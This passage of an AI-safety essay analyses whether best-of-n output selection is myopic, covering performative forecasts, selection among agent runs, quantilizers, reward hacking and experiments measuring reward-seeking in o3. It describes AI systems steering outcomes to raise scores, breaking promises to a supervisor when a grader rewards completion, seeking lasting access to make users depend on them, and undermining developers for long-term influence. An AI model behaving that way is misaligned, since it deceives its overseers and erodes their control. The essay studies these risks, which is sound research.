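Scoring outputs by real outcomes breaks premise 3 outright. This is clearest when the outputs are predictions, as in Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, from the same 2019 series as *Partial Agency*. A system rewarded for predicting the future has an incentive to steer events towards what it predicted if its predictions influence that future. *Non myopia stories* calls a system "consequence-blind" if it does not care about the consequences of its predictions, and treats this as a separate property from myopia. In a causal influence diagram, the prediction affects the world, which in turn affects the score. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, applied this kind of analysis to a question-answering system whose answers could influence the world.

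Machine-learning researchers call such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of automated credit scoring, where customers adjust their finances to suit the model until the model no longer works. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in saying that performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people. But organisations that pay for forecasts usually plan to use them.

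Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what an expert would report in order to get the best score. A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts under which an honest report has the best expected score, provided that the report cannot affect the outcome. Their example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the real probability of a run becomes

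f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, the forecaster gets 1 − 2(1 − p)² if there is a run and 1 − 2p² if there is not. The expected scores for five possible forecasts are as follows.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
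| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecast that a run is certain scores best by this measure. It is not quite accurate, but it beats all three accurate forecasts because it makes the outcome so predictable. A best-of-n system choosing among these five drafts, with a scorer that accounted for readers' reactions, would publish the one most likely to make the bank fail.

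The newspaper publishes, readers withdraw their money, and the score arrives, all within one episode. The forecast is also a single step, so even training with γ = 0 would reward it in full. Myopia removes incentives that depend on later rewards, but here influencing the world increases the current reward.

A system cannot use real outcomes to choose among drafts of the same forecast, because the newspaper publishes only one of them. The scorer has to estimate how each draft would do if published. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists this kind of search for the prediction with the best expected score as one of four ways that AI systems could come to exploit the influence of their predictions. A scorer that ignored readers' reactions would avoid this problem, but it would be worse at identifying which forecast will turn out well.

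The problem in the bank run example is common in mathematical models where a forecast affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the relationship between forecast and outcome is smooth and drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, there is almost surely no forecast between the extremes that is both accurate and best-scoring. In their simulations of 948 random relationships with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. These are toy models, so the results don't show how large the problem would be in practice.

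Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, because a forecast of 90% brings extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the unit withholds extra care and nine in ten of these patients die. Its expected error is 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast that would trigger the care.

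The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment it might give. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct forecast then exists, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the treatment. But the paper also proves that ordinary scoring rules still don't reward that forecast. In the intensive care unit, an honest pair of forecasts leads to extra care and an expected error of 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that extra care would push the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it, the forecast of 90% risk without extra care proves accurate, and the expected error falls to 0.09.

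Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others. If steering the hospital makes the outcome more predictable, all their scores improve equally, so none gains an advantage over the others by steering.

Another approach is to hold the outcome probabilities fixed when scoring drafts. A system that exploits its influence picks the prediction p that maximizes the expected score S(p, f(p)), where f(p) is the outcome probabilities that result from p. In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine systems that choose p while treating the outcome probabilities as given, so no draft scores better by changing the outcome. The only stable results are predictions p* for which p = p* maximizes S(p, f(p*)), and these are accurate.

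An accurate forecast can still cause harm. Suppose the newspaper's system starts by assuming a 50% chance of a bank run, works out how likely a run would be if it published that figure, and repeats the calculation with each new figure until the figure stops changing. It ends up at 10%. If it starts from 70%, it ends up at 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the arbitrary starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest systems would predict only things they cannot influence.

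### Choosing among whole agent runs

Premise 1 fails most clearly when the candidates are whole agent runs, as in Codex's option to make several attempts at a task and keep the best. Each run has already acted by the time the system scores it. Suppose four copies of the scheduling agent each write to the same colleague about Thursday afternoon. The system sends one run's invitation and discards the other three runs, but the colleague has already received four messages. Runs can also affect each other's scores. If the first run books the only free room, the second will find it taken and get a lower score.

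As with the gambler's pulls in *Selection vs Control*, every run has consequences, even a rejected one. Adding more candidates also creates a risk that it does not create for text. If each run has a 1% chance of doing something harmful and irreversible, and the runs are independent, four runs have a 3.9% chance of at least one accident and sixty-four have a 47% chance. The scorer may detect the accident and reject the run, but rejecting it does not undo the harm.

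Developers can restore the premise for some tasks with a sandbox, a sealed copy of the environment where the agent can work without affecting the original. For example, four coding agents can each edit a separate copy of the files, and the system can then apply only the best set of edits. A sandbox helps less when the task involves people. Another model could play the colleague, but the score would then depend on a simulated reply, so the selector would again be choosing by a forecast, as it did with retention.

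Selection among complete runs is not myopic per step, even with perfect sandboxing. A run might spend its first twenty steps building a tool and get a high score because of what the tool does at step 150. The selector compares whole runs, so it favours those early steps for their later effects. Selection can still be myopic per episode, since the score does not depend on anything that happens after the run ends.

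### Why a maximum does not reason about other times

In the button game, an agent with a one-episode goal might still act for the sake of other episodes, but only by reasoning about its own position in time or about what similar agents will do. Finding the largest of n numbers involves neither kind of reasoning. If "press" scores 1 and "refrain" scores 0, the selection code always returns "press", because it cannot represent the possibility that the previous selection had the same result for the same reason.

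In another example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. There is also a 50% chance that their actions will be swapped, so when only one defects, each player's expected payoff is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, since it gives 1 instead of 0.5 if the other cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if the other defects. Alice can work this out without caring about Bob or the future, but she has to know about the swap and average over it. A selector does no averaging, so it picks "cooperate" only if the scorer has already accounted for the swap.

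If the scorer is a capable language model acting as a judge, it may well reason about whether it is in a test, or about what other copies of itself will decide, and could then give "refrain" the higher score in the button game. The selector would release "refrain" without doing any reasoning itself. Similarly, a generator that has concluded that agents like itself should never press the button may write eight drafts that all refrain, and the selector has to pick one of them.

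## Can a myopic selector release the plans of a far-sighted model?

It can, because the selector has to choose among the drafts it gets. Suppose the model behind the scheduling assistant is trying to make the office depend on it over the coming months. Nearly all of the invitations it drafts request permanent access to the five colleagues' calendars, and the scorer rates the drafts only on clarity. The selection code uses only those ratings, but the invitation it releases is probably part of the model's long-term plan.

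### What selection can change

Best-of-n changes how often each response reaches the user, but it can't add a response that the generator would never write. Let p(y) be the chance that the generator writes response y in a single draft, and F(y) the share of its output that scores below y. If no two responses tie and each one is individually unlikely, the chance that best-of-n releases y is very nearly

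n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × p(y).

Since F(y) is at most 1, selecting from sixteen drafts can make a response at most sixteen times as likely as it was before selection. If p(y) is zero, y still has zero probability after selection, however highly the scorer would have rated it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the same limit in training that does change the model. Its toy learner chose from a fixed set of actions and learned by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait, it could not spread.

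Suppose that 99% of the scheduling model's drafts serve its longer aim. The chance that 16 independent drafts all do so is 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. With 64 drafts it is still 53%, and the system would need 299 drafts to have a 95% chance of getting at least one that doesn't serve the aim.

If the scorer doesn't distinguish clean drafts from the other kind, a single clean draft among sixteen has a one in sixteen chance of being selected. Overall, the system then releases a clean draft 1% of the time, the same as without selection. A scorer that always ranked clean drafts first would raise this to only 15%.

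These figures assume that the 1% applies to every prompt. A model might instead serve its aim only when the prompt offers a good opportunity, doing so in every draft for 99% of prompts and in none for the rest. Extra drafts would then never help, because the same model would write them all from the same prompt, and either all of them would serve the aim or none would.

### Planning from one token to the next

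Language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing text. This training does not necessarily produce a generator that looks only one token ahead, because predicting one token well often requires a guess about later ones. After "The animal in the cage is", for example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the animal. In an informal test from 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 preferred "a" when the prompt described an orange predator from India. When the prompt described a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and it continued with "orangutan" after either one. The split may be because writers disagree about which article belongs before "orangutan". The two prompts also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

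That sort of foresight could still serve only the current token. But training can also lead transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, to compute things that help predict later tokens. At each position in a text, the network produces intermediate results that later positions can use. Training reduces the total error over the whole text, so it can strengthen a computation at the fifth token because it helps predict the fortieth, even if it makes the prediction of the sixth slightly worse. For this reason, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concludes that next-token training doesn't make a model optimize only for the next token.

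Ordinary next-token training does not reward steering the text, however. The log-probability that a model q gives to a whole text is a sum over its tokens:

log q(x₁, …, x_T) = log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ | x₁) + … + log q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

A model gets the best expected total score over a text by giving every next token its true probability, which is also the best policy for a model that cares about only one token at a time. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and once it is followed by a strange symbol and then an endless row of the letter a, which is very easy to predict. A model that predicted the symbol too often in order to reach the easy row would only increase its error, because its predictions don't change the text.

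This changes when developers train a model on its own complete responses. Its early tokens then affect the later ones, and the score for the whole response reinforces all of them. The model can learn to avoid openings that tend to lead to low scores.

The first public tests for this, also in 2022, used InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Two researchers wrote more than 1,000 prompts, each asking a model to pick one of two answers with equal probability. One answer was false or abusive, the other was harmless, and both had neutral labels such as "A" and "B". Three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably favoured the harmless answer's label, compared with plain GPT-3 models and with control prompts.

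The researchers first took this as evidence that the models anticipated the words that would follow the label. They later realised that a model could have learned to avoid any label next to abusive text in the prompt, which requires no anticipation. So they designed a follow-up to compare prompts that require the full answer with prompts that require only the label. If a model avoids the label more strongly when it would have to write out the abuse, it is probably accepting a worse first token for the sake of later ones.

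Later evidence came from a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representations as it completed a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before writing any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had therefore chosen an ending in advance and built the line towards it.

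A complete response still counts as a single step here, so a model that plans a rhyme can still be myopic per step. One critic of the 2022 tests doubted that token-level myopia matters for safety at all. Beam search generates text by keeping several partial continuations and looking for the most probable whole. This removes most short-sightedness within a sentence without changing the model, and the critic found it hard to believe that it would affect alignment much. That seems right for sentences, but it matters more whether the model has aims outside the text.

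### What models do when the grader and the developers disagree

We often can't answer that question from a model's outputs alone. A model that pursues whatever its grader (the system that scores it in training) rewards will behave the same way as a model that pursues what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

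Meinke (2026), one of the team, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. His example of hacking without seeking is the boat that goes round in circles, because its controller has no concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking a test result, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking.

The experimenters instilled each belief by continuing to train the model on about 4,600 synthetic documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, in which the belief was true. They did not describe the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not have believed the description or might have recognised a test. The documents described only what the grader or another party preferred and never showed an AI acting on it, since the model might have copied the behaviour.

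Teaching one belief at a time didn't work. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then uses it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader G prefers a feature f while another party D prefers the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's code shows the feature, the gap is

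R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The features were matters of taste, such as single versus double quotation marks.

The team applied this method to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over fourteen coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap changed much less, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

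Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a share of about 300 attempts in each case.

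| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, against what it believed the leadership wanted. Its 87% rate is close to the rate before it read any documents, so most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep its promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a similar result on a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

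Selection could undo much of this good behaviour. Suppose a system made sixteen independent attempts at the promise task, each in its own sandbox, and a scorer checked only whether the task was complete. If the model broke its promise 9% of the time, 78% of such batches would contain at least one attempt that did so, and the scorer would pick that attempt. If the model broke its promise 87% of the time, about nine batches in ten would contain an attempt that kept the promise, but the scorer would still pick one that broke it.

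Decent evidence suggests that the method measures what it is meant to. The team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to flatter the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to flatter. After Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less for a weaker reward hacker based on another model, Kimi K2.5.

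The o3 results come from a single training run, and mostly from coding tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect when running the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking by an amount this test can detect.

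### Why varied training might matter

One possible explanation is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Training on more environments might favor the habit of working out what the grader wants over habits that help in only one environment. As a simplified example, suppose training has 1,000 rounds, spread evenly over the environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets about 100 rounds of reinforcement if there are ten environments, and about ten if there are a hundred. The habit of working out what the grader wants could gain from all 1,000 rounds in both cases, if what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others.

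The hypothesis rests on a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be. The o3 experiments measured a rise in grader-following over the course of one run. They didn't compare runs with different amounts of variety, so they didn't test the hypothesis, which remains a conjecture. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such conjectures.

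### How far ahead do reward-seekers look?

A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily far-sighted. It may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only as a means to some later goal, as a deceptively aligned model would. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both cases, and their experiments can't distinguish the two. To do so, a test would have to change what the model believes about the grader's power over its later goals.

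In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research distinguishes three aims that could all do well in training.

1. A model may seek return on the action. It wants the discounted sum of rewards that will reinforce what it is doing right now, and it doesn't care how its other actions fare.
2. It may seek reward on the episode, and so cooperate with every action that shares the same reward.
3. It may seek influence through deployment. It wants to be the model that does the work after training, even if this means giving up reward now.

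Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals the reward on the episode, so models with the first two aims behave identically. Best-of-n drafts don't distinguish these models either, because each draft is both a single action and a whole episode. The third aim can affect a draft, however. If the highest-scoring invitations make promises that would get the assistant withdrawn next week, a model aiming only for a high score will write them, but one aiming to stay in use will write more modest invitations.

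The second aim is limited to the episode, which Redwood Research defines as the set of actions that share a reward. If a model writes code and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it, the writing and the checking are two episodes, even if they appear in one transcript. Work from many transcripts may also share a single reward and so form one episode. A model that regards its entire deployment as one episode has much more time to gain power for the sake of that episode's reward.

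Developers might be able to distinguish a model that wants reward on the episode from one that wants influence by using what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". They would give the model real control over its own training inside a sealed container and tell it so. A model that wants reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to withdraw the reward afterwards, while a model that wants influence should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and training models to pass the test might teach them to disbelieve such offers.

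The model's aims also matter when the scorer is another copy of the generator. A copy that wants only its own reward gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misbehaviour, so it may be a useful judge. A copy that wants influence through deployment might hide it, because exposing one copy could get both withdrawn.

Real models probably have mixed motives. Redwood Research argues that even a slight interest in long-term power could lead a model to undermine its developers when doing so reduces its reward only slightly. Many such cases arise in output selection. For example, asking for permanent calendar access may not make an invitation any less clear, so a model that cares mainly about its score can add the request without lowering its score. All of this reasoning concerns idealised models, and nobody has shown that a current model fits any of the three descriptions.

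### Incentives from outside the episode

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how even a model that wants only its score for the current episode might care who holds power in ten years.

1. Rewarding an AI for something it did in the past would be very cheap for anyone with enough power. They could go back to a stored transcript and assign it a high reward, or run simulations of the original situation and reward the copies that acted as they wished.
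2. Whoever ends up in power may therefore spend a little on doing this, to encourage AIs to help them.
3. A model that expects this has a reason to please the likely winner now. If it doesn't expect the winner to be its developers, it may act against them.

This can work without anyone contacting the model. It resembles the example of the DEFERENCE and STOP buttons in *Open Problems with Myopia*, where an agent gives up a guaranteed reward because its predecessor might be simulating it.

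The argument depends on what the model counts as reward for this episode. If it cares about that reward no matter when someone assigns it, a reward assigned in ten years counts as much as an immediate one. But rewards in training have always followed soon after the action, so a model might learn to care only about what happens soon and ignore a distant reward. For the argument to work, the model would also have to take speculation about later rewards seriously enough to risk an ordinary one. Redwood Research itself calls the idea plausible but "quite uncertain".

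Developers can remove part of the incentive by deleting transcripts so that nobody can later train on them, though this would not rule out simulations. Redwood Research also suggests training copies of a model in situations that look identical but have rewards designed by different people, then deploying only the copy that learned from the developers' rewards. The hope is that this copy would ignore incentives from anyone else.

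Making the scores final before release is enough to make the selector myopic, but it would not ensure that the generator is myopic too. A generator that expected someone to rescore its drafts later could write all of them with that person in mind, and the selector would still release one.

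## What can still go wrong within a single selected output?

Best-of-n can't rescue a generator whose drafts are nearly all bad, but since it makes no response more than n times as likely, it does limit how often a rare kind of bad draft reaches the user. The same limit holds for a whole set of responses, such as every invitation that reveals a colleague's medical history. The system has to draw one of these before it can release one, so if A is the set and p is the chance that a single draft falls in it,

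P(the released output is in A) ≤ P(at least one draft is in A) ≤ np.

An output that the model writes once in a million drafts therefore has at most a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of release when n is 16. This bound holds for any scorer, even one that an attacker has rewritten to put the most harmful draft first.

Because A is a set, the bound also covers bad outputs that come in many versions. A reader of *explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction to a related method, asked whether a superintelligent system could generate thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action to make it more likely that one is selected. Under best-of-n, the variations matter only if they raise p, the total probability that a draft is dangerous. They could raise p if the generator were optimized to get the action selected, and the bound does not limit p.

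Once np reaches 1, the bound rules nothing out. With 64 drafts, for example, it gives no guarantee against anything the model writes, on average, at least once in every 64 drafts. Rare outputs also appear under heavy use: a service that answers a million requests a day with single drafts would release a one-in-a-million output about once a day, and best-of-16 could raise that to about 16 times a day.

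### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often measure the effect of selection by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. For each output the system might release, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over what the system actually releases. The result is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

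which is 0.64 for four drafts, 1.84 for sixteen and 3.17 for sixty-four.

The formula follows from the rank of the winning draft. If a draft outscores a share u of the model's output, selection multiplies its probability by nuⁿ⁻¹, as before. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the winning draft, log u averages −1/n, and substituting this average gives the formula.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this figure is only an upper limit on the divergence, although many papers treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a scorer that prefers 1. However many drafts the system takes, at most it outputs 1 every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model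 is unlikely to write the same output twice among the n drafts, which is usually true of long texts.

The divergence is an average, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. A divergence of 1.84, taken alone, would allow a one-in-a-million event to become as likely as one in six. The factor-of-n bound is much stricter for such events, so it is the one to rely on when the concern is a rare catastrophe rather than a general drift in style.

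### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer around the same kind of guarantee while working at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top 10%, say, instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected cost of a quantilizer that uses the top 10% is at most ten times that of an action drawn from the original distribution. With the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

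These limits hold for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms the designers never thought of. Best-of-n has the same kind of limit, with a factor of n, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. But a quantilizer's picks score higher on average under the same limit. The best of ten drafts outscores 91% of the model's output on average, while a random pick from the top tenth outscores 95%. MIRI reports that no strategy with the same limit on harm does better than quantilization.

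An engineer could approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 drafts and picking at random from the best 100. This would make no kind of output more than ten times as likely, whereas picking the single best draft could make some kinds a thousand times as likely. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n simpler and almost as good. That seems fair for a small number of drafts, but drawing more weakens the limit under best-of-n and leaves it unchanged under quantilization.

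Both guarantees are relative to the starting distribution, so a tenfold increase in risk that may be acceptable when starting from a cautious person's ordinary behaviour may not be when starting from a model that reinforcement learning has taught to chase scores. In another comment on the same introduction, a reader therefore suggests starting from a language model that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. This would probably be safer, but the reader expects it to perform worse.

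### Selecting at every step

The factor-of-n bound applies to one selection, and it weakens quickly if the system selects repeatedly while building a result. Suppose an agent does harm only if it makes three particular choices in a row, and it makes each with probability 0.05, whatever it chose before. A single run does harm with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

If the system makes four complete runs in sandboxes and keeps one, the risk at most quadruples, to one in 2,000. Suppose it instead draws four options for the first choice, keeps the one with the highest score, and then does the same for the second and third choices. Both methods sample twelve choices in total. At each step, the chance that at least one of the four options is the harmful one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If the harmful option always scores highest, the chance that the system picks all three harmful options is 0.185³,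 or about one in 157, which is 51 times the original risk.

Selecting at each step is riskier because it effectively searches all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of the sampled options, while selecting among whole runs compares only four. In general, best-of-n at each of T steps can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to nᵀ. With four options at each of ten steps, this limit is about a million, so it doesn't rule out a one-in-a-million sequence becoming certain.

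Beirami and colleagues prove a corresponding result for text that a system builds block by block, keeping the best of n continuations each time. The limit on the divergence is the single-selection limit multiplied by the expected number of blocks. For three blocks and n = 4, it rises from 0.64 to 1.91. The reason to use the method is that it generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples per selection.

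Quantilizers have the same weakness. MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer trades stocks by picking a top-10% action each day, the guarantee covers each day separately, but several moderately unusual days could add up to a very unusual month.

### A high score for bad work

For outputs the model writes fairly often, the factor-of-n bound is too loose to help, and the quality of the scorer matters more. Every practical scorer leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring as compression, in which a number or a pass mark stands in for many requirements. Quite different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then get the same score.

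These errors tend to affect which draft is selected, because the highest-scoring draft is often one the scorer has overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Farquhar and colleagues would call selecting an overrated draft single-step reward hacking, because it takes only one action.

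*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows the effect exactly in an example where a model can write only five outputs. The scorer judges the first three fairly well but badly overrates the last two.

| Output | Chance per draft | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

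If Fᵢ is the probability that a draft scores no higher than output i, best-of-n releases output i with probability Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ. Averaging over the five outputs gives the following results.

| Drafts | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

With eight drafts, the system has a 75% chance of drawing the excellent output c at least once, and only a 28% chance of drawing d or e, which both score higher than c. With sixty-four drafts, the chance of drawing d or e is 93%. As the number of drafts grows, true quality falls towards 0.10, the quality of output e, even though the average score keeps rising.

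No step in this process involves planning ahead. The five outputs have no aims, and the selection code has no information about the scorer's mistakes. As Wahi points out, an optimizer can exploit a defect without understanding it, so making the selector myopic does nothing to prevent this kind of failure.

The factor-of-n bound still holds in the example. Output e has a 0.5% chance of appearing in a single draft, so the bound limits its chance of release from sixty-four drafts to 32%. Its actual chance is 27%. The bound is too weak to prevent the fall in quality.

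In a second version of the example, the scorer instead gives 0.90 to output a, which is worthless but makes up half of all drafts. True quality then falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with two drafts and 0.05 with four. The probability of output a less than doubles, because it starts at one half, but this increase removes almost all of the value. Keeping the system close to its original behaviour therefore gives little protection when the bad output that the scorer rates highest is already common.

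### When extra drafts help and when they hurt

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways in which true quality can change as selection gets stronger.

- It can rise throughout.
- It can rise and then fall, as in the first version of Wahi's example. This is the pattern that they call reward hacking.
- It can fall and then rise.
- It can fall from the start, as in the second version.

They relate these patterns to whether true quality rises or falls with the score at the two ends of the scoring range. The top end matters most when n is large, since almost every released output comes from there. If the drafts with the highest scores are worse than those just below them, quality eventually falls as n grows.

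Quality can follow patterns other than the four presented as the only possibilities. Suppose that the lowest-scoring half of a model's output is bad, the next 40% is good, the next 9.9% is bad and the top 0.1% is good. Best-of-3 then releases a good output 61% of the time, best-of-45 about 5% of the time and best-of-3,000 about 95% of the time, so quality rises, falls and rises again. A developer who sees quality rise or fall as the number of drafts grows can't be sure that the trend will continue.

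The simplest remedy is to stop adding drafts when one more would no longer improve true quality. Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm called HedgeTune that finds this point, which would be eight drafts in the first version of Wahi's example. HedgeTune needs a sample of outputs with both the ordinary score and a more trustworthy one, perhaps from a slower and more expensive judge. It needs this sample only once, but its result depends on how accurate the more trustworthy score is.

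Soft best-of-n can also help. It picks a draft at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0, all n drafts are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt, using a score they had deliberately made misleading for the highest-scoring responses. When the score was wrong for only the top 5%, the best value of λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 drafts onward.

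They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong, and used each to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Several of the small models showed the rise and fall, and a suitable λ or number of responses avoided the fall. When a small model's scores ran counter to true quality throughout, it was best not to select at all. The larger model's scores served as the measure of true quality, so the results don't show how well the methods handle mistakes that both models share.

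### A scorer that distrusts unusual drafts

Instead of limiting the number of drafts, developers can make the scorer more pessimistic about drafts that it is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. On a typical response, the prediction is good. On an unusual one it tends to be poor, and the system subtracts a penalty in proportion to the error. The adjusted score is

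score − λ × prediction error.

They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with up to 512 drafts per question. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of drafts, and then the accuracy at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
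|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss from extra drafts on all three benchmarks. But on the two harder ones, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. This suggests that the reward model made the results worse there, and a developer would need another measure of quality to discover that.

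Part of the penalty's benefit may come from a preference for familiar formatting. In one example, the reward model gave the top score among 1,000 responses to a long wrong answer that didn't follow the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably made the answer look unusual, so the second network may not have detected the faulty reasoning.

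Preferring typical drafts has the same limit as the factor-of-n bound. It helps when bad outputs are unusual, but if the scheduling model asks for permanent calendar access in 99% of its invitations, it would favour drafts that make that request. The experiments also measured correctness, not safety. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety tasks but have not tested this.

### A safety filter before the selection

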